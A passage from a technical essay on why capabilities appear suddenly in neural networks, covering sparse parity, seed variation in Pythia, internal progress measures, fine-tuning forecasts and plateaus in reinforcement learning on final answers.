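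In a third experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions were consistent with two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. Only the second rule is correct in English. On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other. With 80 seeds per size, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, though it was sometimes the wrong rule.

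### Ten runs at each size of Pythia

The Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues analysed provide more direct evidence that larger models learn sooner. The average learning time on the copying task fell with model size. All ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but only some did at smaller sizes.

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate were 74%, all ten would still succeed about 5% of the time. The rate also depends on the skill. Most seeds still lacked indirect object identification at around 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

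The repeated runs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the original Pythia models. The runs differ in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, so either could account for the differences in timing. *PolyPythias* found language model training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. That finding is compatible with large differences on a single copying prompt, because broader measures average over many skills.

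*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports evidence against the speed explanation. It tracked several skills, including indirect object identification, as Pythia models of different sizes trained. The skills tended to develop after the same number of tokens regardless of model size. Every model processed about 2.1 million tokens per step, so differences in batch size cannot explain the agreement.

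The two findings may concern different ranges of model size. Extra size could speed up learning only to a point. The original Pythia family also has only one run per size, so a moderate trend could be hard to see if learning times vary greatly between seeds.

For some skills, learning times vary little across seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measured when induction heads formed, using three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. The standard deviation across seeds was about 2% to 16% of the learning time. With σ = 0.15 and γ = 0.5, the success rate would rise from 10% to 90% as model size slightly more than doubled, so emergence across scale would look much the same for every seed.

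The formula also assumes that models keep the skills they acquire. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed this for their four tasks, but *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes an exception. On a logical deduction task, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model reached 28% at step 100,000 and later fell to 4%. The paper places the model "right at the capacity boundary" for this task. A model with too little capacity might lose a skill as it learns others, but one training curve is not enough to establish the cause.

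Even when every size trains for the same number of steps, an apparent jump may not reflect a new skill. *Pythia* (2023) lists benchmark scores for each model after 93,000 steps. On WSC, a yes-or-no test of what a pronoun refers to, the models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters all scored 36.5%, while the 410-million model scored 62.5%. The identical scores suggest that three of the models gave the same answer to every question. Always giving the opposite answer would score 63.5%, so the 410-million model probably just defaulted to that answer, even though a graph ending at that size would seem to show emergence.

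### How width affects parity learning

Sparse parity lets researchers vary network size while keeping the task and the data fixed. Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with between 1 and 3 million neurons on strings of 30, 40 and 50 bits with three hidden positions. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with fresh examples at every step.

Widening the networks reduced the learning time at first, but the improvement levelled off. In very wide networks, the main benefit of extra width was that fewer runs were exceptionally slow. If the networks had been searching at random, learning would have sped up in proportion to the number of neurons. For 50-bit strings, a searcher that tests one random triple per step needs 19,600 steps on average, and ten working in parallel need about 1,960.

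The hidden-progress view explains this levelling off, because extra neurons cannot remove the need for many examples. They do make it more likely that some neurons start with favourable weights, which helps the network avoid the worst delays.

The effect of width on emergence depends on when training stops. If it stops after a typical run has learned the parity but before the slowest runs have, more width raises the success rate. If it stops before even the fastest runs succeed, a wider network may still fail every time. Parity therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a large enough model will acquire any skill within a fixed training time.

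Width helps more when data is scarce. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, networks reused a fixed set of examples, with 50 runs for each combination of network width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples. Width did act as a parallel search here, because a wider network is more likely to include neurons whose starting weights let them detect the hidden positions from less data.

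The same paper derives a limit on how much luck can achieve. If a network has r parameters and trains for T steps with gradients accurate to τ, then for at least one choice of hidden positions

chance of learning anything about the parity ≤ 2 · r · T / (τ² · C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Since 1/τ² corresponds roughly to the number of examples, the limit rises in proportion to network size, training time and data. It is an upper limit, so a network can do much worse.

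The paper also proves that a wider network can learn from fewer examples if each neuron starts with connections to only s of the n bits, where s is smaller than k. The network then needs about (n/k)^s neurons and (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. For k = 6 hidden positions among n = 120 bits, 400 neurons with 8,000 examples (s = 2) should work about as well as 8,000 neurons with 400 examples (s = 3), ignoring constant factors.

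Language models mostly train on new text, just as the networks in Barak and colleagues' experiments trained on new parity examples. But a rare skill may appear in so few passages that the lack of examples limits how well models learn it. Larger models might then have more of an advantage than we would expect from the experiments with unlimited parity data.

The shape of a model matters as well as its number of parameters. On Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, more attention heads lowered the final loss, possibly because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. With the total width held at 128, a transformer with 128 one-dimensional heads still learned the task quickly. Extra layers did not help. A graph with only the number of parameters on its axis would not show these differences.

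### Larger models that also see more data

Developers often train larger models on more text, so a skill found only in the larger models may come from the additional training. Training computation, the horizontal axis of Wei and colleagues' graphs, increases with both model size and the amount of data.

In Nam and colleagues' solvable model, training uses computation most efficiently when it lasts just long enough for the model to learn all the skills it has room for. Larger models should therefore train for longer, with the number of steps growing as N^(α+1), where N is the number of skills that fit. With α = 0.6, a model with room for ten times as many skills should train for about 40 times as many steps.

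If training length grows as N^δ, the exponent γ in the formula for success rates becomes γ + δ. The table shows how strong this effect could be for σ = 0.5.

| Effect of size on learning speed (γ) | Growth of training with size (δ) | Increase in size for success to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 13-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.4-fold |

In the second row, larger models learn no faster than small ones, yet the skill emerges over a narrower range of sizes than in the first row. Comparing finished models from such a family cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of longer training. Plotting performance against pretraining loss, as Du and colleagues did, does not separate them either, because larger size and longer training both lower the loss.

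Pythia avoids this problem by training every size on the same amount of text, but its repeated runs stop at 410 million parameters. Researchers would need repeated runs of models about 30 to 170 times that size to find out how much of the gap between GPT-3's and LaMDA's arithmetic thresholds was due to chance.

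## Whether internal measurements can foresee a jump

On the hidden-progress view, a network moves towards a solution long before its loss falls, so measuring its weights or activations might give warning of a jump. Such a progress measure could detect that something inside the network is changing, identify the skill that the change will produce, or predict when the skill will arrive. A developer who knows only that something is changing doesn't know which skill to test for, or how soon.

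Most of the evidence comes from researchers who examined saved checkpoints after seeing the jump. To test whether a measurement can predict a jump, researchers have to record their predictions before it happens. They also have to include networks that never jump, to find out how often the measurement gives a false alarm.

### How far the weights have moved

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any number computed from the state of training that helps predict how much more training the network needs. This definition is broad enough to include the step count of a program that tries candidate sets in a fixed order, and only a search without memory has no progress measure.

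Their measure for sparse parity is the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = the maximum over i of |w_i(t) − w_i(0)|.

Computing ρ does not require the hidden positions, because the maximum covers all the weights. (The Fourier gap also grew during training in one type of network, but calculating it does require them.)

However, ρ rises even when a network is learning nothing, because noise from the batches pushes every weight around. Suppose each step moves a relevant weight by β on average, with random variation of size σ. After t steps the drift has added up to βt, while the random part is only about σ√t. The largest of n purely random movements is around σ√(2t · ln n), so the drift stands out only when

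t > 2 · (σ/β)² · ln n.

With 50 weights and a drift one hundredth the size of the noise, this takes about 78,000 steps. After a tenth of that time, the accumulated drift is only a third as large as the movement that noise alone would produce.

A rising curve therefore means little without a comparison. Barak and colleagues compared networks learning parity with networks trained on noise, and the curves clearly differed while the parity loss was still flat. This is good evidence that ρ can detect a change. In a small parity network, the weight that has moved furthest may even indicate a hidden position, but a single weight in a language model has no such obvious meaning.

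Predicting the date of the jump is harder, and Barak and colleagues do not try to model how ρ changes over time. Their disjoint-PolyNet shows what such a prediction would require. If the relevant weights start at 1 and have reached w, the share of the time to divergence that has already passed is

1 − w^(−(k−2)).

The same value of ρ can predict very different times for the jump, depending on the number of hidden positions, k. Suppose ρ is 0.2, so that w = 1.2. If k is 3, 17% of the time until the jump has passed, and the remaining wait is five times as long as the training so far. If k is 6, 52% has passed, and the remaining wait is slightly shorter than the training so far.

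A researcher could in principle infer k from earlier readings, but these differ little between values of k. The weight would have passed 1.1 after 55% of the elapsed time if k = 3 and after 61% if k = 6, and batch noise could easily hide this difference. In an ordinary network, the timing of the jump also depends on the step size, the initial weights and the architecture. A researcher would have to calibrate ρ on completed runs of the same task before using it to predict when a jump will occur.

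### Measures taken from a finished network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found more specific measures for a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it showed grokking, doing well on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

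They began by working out how the finished network does the sum. It represents each number as an angle, combines the angles of the two inputs, and compares the result with every possible answer. At a frequency f, the score for the answer c is proportional to

cos(f · (a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues then defined two progress measures. The restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output at those five frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do using the final method alone. The excluded loss removes those parts. They calculated it on the training pairs, where it measures how well the network could do from memory.

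Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but the restricted loss started to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was gradually replacing memorization with the general method. The test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution.

A researcher watching the network after 5,000 passes could not have calculated either measure, because both require knowing which five of the 56 frequencies the finished network uses. There are about 3.8 million possible combinations, and Nanda and colleagues knew the right one because they had analysed the finished network.

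They also tracked two quantities that require less knowledge. One measures how concentrated the network's weights are on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones, but it rose sharply only while the test loss was already dropping. The other is the sum of the squared weights, which fell smoothly before the drop. But a falling sum does not identify a skill, because weight decay can shrink the weights of any network that already fits its training data.

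Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the transition will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that researchers still typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers might improve on this by deriving a measure from one finished network and applying it to a new run or a larger model that does not yet have the skill. This would work only if both networks used the same mechanism, and it could not help with a skill that no model has yet acquired.

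### Quiet features

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, took their measures from standard algorithms instead of finished networks. They trained transformers on ten tasks, with 18,544 training runs in total. Five tasks involved graphs, which are sets of points joined by links: breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest path, topological sorting and minimum spanning tree. The others were:

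- binary addition
- binary multiplication
- majority of majorities, which splits a string of bits into four groups and asks for the majority among the groups' own majorities
- maximum subarray, which asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum
- activity selection, which asks for the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time.

For each amount of computation, the researchers selected the configuration with the lowest loss on new examples. As computation increased, this loss stayed flat or fell slowly and then dropped steeply on six of the ten tasks: addition, multiplication, majority of majorities, maximum subarray, activity selection and breadth-first search. Similar drops occurred within single training runs. No network saw an example twice, so the drops were not grokking.

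Problem size also mattered. On maximum subarray, the drop appeared only for lists of more than 16 numbers.

Naidu and colleagues examined the networks with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token position on 10,000 new examples and kept the best layer for each position. They also probed networks with random weights as a baseline.

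The quantities were intermediate results of well-known algorithms, such as the carry bit in addition. Another was the queue of points still to be explored in breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point. The probes could partly read both before the loss began to fall steeply. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. Other quantities, which they call loud features, became readable only during or after the drop. One is the largest sum of any stretch of numbers ending at the current one, which the standard algorithm for maximum subarray tracks.

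A network learning binary addition, for example, can make internal progress without getting better answers. Apart from the leading digit, which is the final carry, each digit of the sum is the parity of the two digits being added and any carry. If the digits being added are random, the carry alone gives no information about that digit of the sum. Naidu and colleagues similarly suggest that the loss stays flat because these tasks require several components to work together.

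They then tested whether the networks needed the quiet features. For an activation vector x and a probe with weights w and offset b, they replaced x with

x − (w · x + b) / |w|² · w.

This is the smallest change that makes the probe assign each value a probability of one half. The table shows how much more accuracy fell than when a random direction was removed instead.

| Task | Feature removed | Additional fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
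|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | 50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | 75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | 6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.05 |
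| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | 43.6 |

Eight of the ten effects were statistically significant. The carry mattered in every case, but the next bit of the first number made no difference to 16-bit addition and was almost essential for 32-bit addition. A probe can therefore find information that the network does not use, at least not in the form the probe detects.

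The ablations are also better evidence about finished networks than about the plateau. In an earlier version of the paper from 2025, Naidu and colleagues report that the 16-bit addition network had a loss below one billionth before the ablation, so it had already mastered the task. Many quiet features became harder to read after the drop, possibly because the networks switched to other representations, so the carry that a probe finds on the plateau may not be the one the finished network uses.

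In principle, researchers could use probes of this kind on a task that no network has solved yet, provided that they know an algorithm for the task and a program can calculate its intermediate values. That is easy for addition, but nobody has a list of intermediate values to look for in a skill such as recognizing irony.

Naidu and colleagues classified features as quiet or loud after they knew when the loss had fallen. They also chose features for tasks that showed a drop, so their results do not show how often the same features appear in networks that never solve the task. A probe that finds the carry identifies one component of addition, but it does not show how many others are missing or how long they will take to form.

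### Fine-tuning weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made predictions without studying the mechanism. They found that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a particular task, makes a skill appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that with more fine-tuning examples the skill appears in even weaker models.

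They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, and described its performance on a task as

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is roughly the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which the skill appears. After fine-tuning on D examples, the threshold becomes

E(D) = u · (log D)^v + C.

The researchers estimated the constants by fine-tuning checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should acquire the skill with no fine-tuning.

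The predictions were checked against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same family, OpenLLaMA. The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions that need everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). On all four, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one.

Snell and colleagues tested how early the method works by leaving out the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and repeating the predictions. For each skill, the table compares the compute used to train the first model that showed it with the compute used to train the strongest model needed for a successful prediction.

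| Test | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Predictions from even weaker checkpoints failed, sometimes by a wide margin. Snell and colleagues contrast these leads with the thousandfold lead OpenAI reported for skills that smaller models already showed.

Fine-tuning therefore goes further than the internal measures, since it gives a threshold for a specific skill with a known error. But the test was not blind, because the larger models already existed and had the skills. Snell and colleagues also compared different formulas for E(D) on the same four tests, so the formula they preferred may be partly tuned to those tests. All four skills did appear, so the results can't show how often the method predicts a skill that then fails to appear.

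Snell and colleagues also made one prediction about a skill that had not yet appeared. Meta's LLaMA 2 models have up to 70 billion parameters, and none solved more than 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The researchers estimated from fine-tuning that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this estimate without a larger model trained on the same data.

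The APPS forecast also shows that a small error in the loss can cause a large error in the predicted model size. The predicted threshold was 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large. At that rate, a forecast that was off by 0.1 nats would still count as a success, but its predicted size would be off by a factor of almost three. The effect is smaller for smaller models, whose loss falls faster as they grow.

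It is unclear whether fine-tuning measures the kind of hidden progress seen in sparse parity. Suppose a network needs a million examples of a skill to learn it, and only one in 10,000 ordinary training examples involves that skill. After 900,000 relevant examples, the network may still perform at chance. If fine-tuning continues the same process at the same rate, the network will learn the skill after another 100,000 relevant examples, while ordinary training would need another billion examples of all kinds. The number of fine-tuning examples needed would then directly measure how much ordinary training remains. But near the start of the plateau, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would have no visible effect.

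Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning accelerates a change already under way or brings out an ability the model already has. Their method would measure progress along a plateau only in the first case.

### Counting rare successes

The PassUntil method, which Hu and colleagues describe in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), also uses only the network's outputs. A model attempts the same problem until it has solved it r times, where r is often just 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated chance of success is r/K. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method's resolution as infinite in theory.

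The number of attempts limits how small a success rate can be measured. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. Estimates for single problems are also very rough. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem needs 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once, but in 95% of cases the actual number is between about 250 and 37,000, so a usable trend requires many problems.

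Researchers can extend such a trend to larger models, but this cannot reveal a skill that nobody thought to test. Any date they predict for a jump also depends on the trend continuing.

PassUntil does not work on sparse parity because it applies only to tasks on which random guessing never succeeds. Random guessing gets a parity right half the time, so a network on a plateau would pass after two attempts on average, whether it had just started training or was about to solve the task.

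The survey also describes proxy tasks, which are simpler tests whose results correlate strongly with an ability that emerges later. Confirming such a correlation requires some models that already have the ability, so a proxy for an entirely new skill would be a guess until the skill appeared.

### The shape of the loss around a checkpoint

The local learning coefficient describes how freely a network's weights can vary near a minimum of the loss without increasing the loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates this coefficient at a series of checkpoints during training.

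The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of low-loss weight settings near a minimum shrinks. The volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. With two weights, a and b, and a loss of a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. The coefficient is lower when the weights can vary more freely without raising the loss much.

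Researchers can estimate λ by letting the weights move randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises. This requires no knowledge of how the network solves the task, so λ could reveal a change that nobody had anticipated, but as a single number it does not identify the skill involved. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method for finding hidden breakthroughs comes closer to identifying an unforeseen skill because it groups the tokens that a change affects, though someone still has to interpret the groups.

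The theory behind the coefficient also suggests a way to date a jump. It concerns an idealized learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights against n examples. This learner favours the region with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · ln n.

With few examples, the learner can settle in a region with a low λ even if another region has a lower loss. With more examples, the loss matters more, and the learner switches to the region with the lower loss. If the second region's loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 10 higher, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples.

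This calculation requires the loss and λ of a region the network has not reached yet. Gradient descent may also switch to that region much later than the idealized learner would. On sparse parity, a predicted date for the jump based only on how well each solution fits the data would be far too early, because it would ignore the time spent searching for the hidden positions.

In a language model, a rare skill barely affects the average loss, so a coefficient calculated from that loss may not visibly change when the model learns the skill. Researchers could instead calculate the coefficient on examples of one skill, but they would have to choose the skill in advance.

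### False alarms and blind tests

The rate of false alarms matters because most skills are not about to appear at any given moment. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 skills, of which ten will appear before the next checkpoint. A measure that detects nine of the ten and gives a false alarm for 5% of the others will produce about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms will be right.

Comparing parity training with training on noise cannot establish this rate for language models. A language model's weights change throughout training for many reasons, so the measure has to distinguish a skill that is about to appear from many others that are still developing or will never appear.

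Sparse parity would nevertheless be a good setting for a first blind test. One team could train some networks on parity tasks with different numbers of bits and hidden positions, train others on random labels, and save checkpoints from the flat part of each run. A second team would receive only the checkpoints and predict which networks will succeed, which positions matter, and how many more steps each network needs. The step predictions would have to be more accurate than a simple guess based on how long earlier runs took.

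A similar test on language models could use the public Pythia checkpoints. Researchers would list skills that the early checkpoints lack, including some that the final models may also lack, and record a prediction of whether and when each will appear. They would then test the later checkpoints and count the missed skills, false alarms and timing errors. The test would be blind only if nobody had already published when those skills appear in Pythia.

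## Whether reinforcement learning on final answers recreates the parity problem

The training described so far gives a network the correct output for every example. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes its own answers and a program scores them. With an outcome reward, an answer scores 1 if its final result is right and 0 otherwise. An answer with nine of its ten steps right still scores 0 if the mistake makes the final result wrong, the same score as nonsense. Similarly, a learner that knows two of the three hidden positions in a parity problem does no better than guessing.

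### How rare successes produce a plateau

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the gradient is zero.

Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a batch of 1,000 attempts contains no success is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, and the model learns nothing from such a batch.

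A simple case shows what happens over a longer period. Let a single adjustable number θ set the probability of a right answer, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is p, and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Following this gradient in very small steps gives

dp/dt = p² · (1 − p)².

When p is small, this is almost the same as dw/dt = w², the equation for the relevant weights in the disjoint-PolyNet with three hidden positions. The wait is about 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting success rate. The table shows a model whose success rate starts at one in 10,000.

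| Success rate | Share of the time needed to reach 50% | Chance of no success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.02% | 50% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.004% |

The success rate would plateau for a long time and then jump. A model that starts at 20% would reach 50% about 1,500 times sooner.

Reinforcement learning on final answers has a learning curve like parity's, but the obstacle is that correct answers are rare. A single correct answer can give the model a complete solution to imitate, whereas a parity network guesses half its answers correctly and those guesses provide almost no information about the hidden positions. Researchers can also track progress without inspecting the model's internals by counting rare successes, as PassUntil does.

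The length of the plateau also depends on how well the model performs before reinforcement learning, which can be worse than chance. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a task in which a model must find a path through a graph with 25 branches leading from the start. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed 4% of the time, so it would solve about half of the problems within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of 50 problems because it strongly favoured wrong branches.

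*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar dependence on the starting model for a network that writes its answer token by token, when only the last layer is trained. If the starting model gives the right answer a probability of α, the number of scored attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/α. For a model that guesses ten tokens with ten options each, α is one in 10 billion. In the worst case, the number of attempts grows exponentially with answer length for any training method that uses only outcome rewards. Scoring each token as the model writes it avoids this growth, because finding ten tokens one at a time takes about 100 guesses.

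### Parity with a few worked solutions

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50-bit strings. Every bit counted towards the answer, so the networks did not have to find which ones mattered. In one experiment, a quarter of the examples gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After next-token training on 12.8 million examples, the networks still scored about 50% when they always output the most probable next token.

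The networks had nevertheless learned the method. When the researchers sampled from the networks' probabilities instead, the networks wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and got the right answer. The rest of the time they guessed, so their overall accuracy was 62.5%. Always choosing the most probable token hid this ability because, after the first running parity, stopping had a probability of about 60% and continuing only 40%. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping once worked solutions make up more than a third of the data, and the networks began to succeed without reinforcement learning at that same threshold.

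Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from chance to 100% almost immediately. Long answers were always right and short ones only half the time, so keeping the correct answers and training on them doubles the odds of a long answer. If long answers have a share p before a round of this training, their share afterwards is

2p / (1 + p).

One round raises a method's share from 25% to 40%, past the threshold of a third. Reaching that threshold takes six rounds from a share of 1% and nineteen from one in a million. A rarer method also requires more data to learn and more attempts per round. The proof uses a simplified network and a reward that checks the written steps, but the experiments worked with a reward for the final answer alone.

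The plateau in this experiment came before reinforcement learning, during training on correct examples. Reinforcement learning ended it quickly because the networks could already produce worked solutions. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it started from very early checkpoints. The same limit appeared with seven-digit multiplication when only 10% of the examples showed the working. None of three runs learned the method from the examples, so reinforcement learning had no worked solutions to reinforce.

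### A jump after hundreds of steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a plateau during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented a programming language for a puzzle in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

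When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test case, training stalled. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. They took a model trained this way and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

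Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the model discovering the key strategy, but steady reinforcement of rare successes could look the same. Each step used 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.01%, about 93% of steps would contain no success. In the simple case above, the rise from 0.01% to 1% takes 99% of the wait, so a graph that shows only that the rate is below 1% could hide a hundredfold improvement.

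The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, but its true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn a practically useless skill into a reliable one, but it doesn't show that the model entirely lacked the skill at the start.

Partial credit did not help on a harder family of puzzles. The partial score rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. A program can pass some tests with a strategy that will never pass all of them, so a higher partial score does not necessarily bring the model closer to a solution.

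A plateau can also occur when the starting model occasionally succeeds. In another experiment, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve some of the basic problems, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the beginning. The success rate on the training problems stayed near zero for most of the first 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%.

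### Counting successes before training

If the wait depends on how often a model succeeds, the starting success rate should predict which runs learn a skill within a fixed amount of training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small transformers trained on puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens most chests, but a few open only with another tool. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often this switch appeared in the training games.

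Of 210 reinforcement learning runs, 138 did not learn to switch for any of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 did so for all nine, and 19 did so for some. The results were bimodal, like those of the small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained on addition. None of 90 runs learned to switch when at most one of 232 decisions after two failures in the training games was a switch. Reinforcement learning made switching less likely, because it kept rewarding use of the key, which usually worked.

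The best predictor was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch. If an attempt at a problem succeeds in this way with probability q and a group contains N attempts, the group counts with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Adding up each group's chance of success gives the expected number of successful groups, which researchers can calculate before training. A run had a 10% chance of learning the skill when this number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, were one in 10,000 on every problem, the expected number of successful groups would be about 10, and the run would have about a 10% chance of learning the skill.

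With four or eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, so more training can make up for a low starting rate. The count treats repeated successes in one group as a single success, which explains why larger groups did worse for the same total number of attempts. For example, 256 attempts at one problem with a 10% success rate give one successful group, whereas four attempts at each of 64 such problems give about 22.

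Without a restart, 9 of 10 runs succeeded, but only 3 of 10 did when the researchers split the budget among eight fresh starts. A search without memory would have lost nothing from the split, so training must have been making useful progress during the plateau, as it does in parity. With only ten runs per setting, the size of the effect is uncertain.

The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and training methods. A lower learning rate, for instance, doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed. The largest models had 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues have not yet tested this figure on an ordinary language model.

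### Easier problems along the way

Developers usually train on problems of varying difficulty, which can give a model the early successes it needs. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a task in which a simplified transformer applies L operations in turn and earns a reward only if the final state is right. With d possible states, the success rate is approximately

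1/d + (1 − 1/d) · Δ^L,

where Δ measures how strongly the model favours the correct result of each operation over unrelated ones. The first term comes from lucky guesses, which earn rewards but teach almost nothing about the steps, as in parity. The second depends on a product, like the accuracy of the disjoint-PolyNet.

If Δ is 0.9, this product is 59% for 5 operations, 21% for 15 and 0.9% for 45. Raising Δ to 0.99 increases the last figure to 64%. Practice on short problems prepares the model for longer ones by improving the individual steps, even while its score on the longer ones stays flat. Huang and colleagues proved that large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus between jumps; smaller gaps shorten them. When the gap is large, the model has almost solved the short problems, which then provide little further signal, before it can start learning the next ones.

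They found the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply, rewarding only exactly correct products. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on every length from three to nine digits learned the lengths in order, each soon after the one before. When they trained only on lengths of three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. Even with every length included, accuracy rose at one length after another, as it does on individual tasks in multitask sparse parity.

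Easier problems help only if they exercise the skill that the harder task requires. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small Qwen model to find paths in graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model received no rewards and learned nothing. Mixing in graphs with five branches of five nodes enabled it to solve the original task. Graphs with only two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Graphs with five very short branches also failed, because the model could solve them by looking up a single link.

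The researchers also tried three methods intended to provide a better signal, including rewards for individual steps, but all three failed on the hard graphs. Two of these methods judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed. If none do, every step gets the same score. When a stronger model generated the continuations, the scores varied, but the model being trained still did not learn the task. A more detailed reward is therefore not enough by itself to remove a plateau.

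On smaller graphs, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, ordinary reinforcement learning and all three alternatives worked. Prakash and Buvanesh note that earlier studies of these methods typically began with models that already succeeded reasonably often. Such studies are evidence that learning can start promptly when success is common, but they provide little evidence about skills the starting model almost never shows.

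The same task can fall on either side of this divide, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model learned three- and four-digit multiplication within 100 training steps, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when they trained it only on five-digit problems. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to multiply five- and six-digit numbers under the same kind of reward. The two models come from different generations of Qwen and had different earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

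## What parity implies for forecasting sudden capability gains

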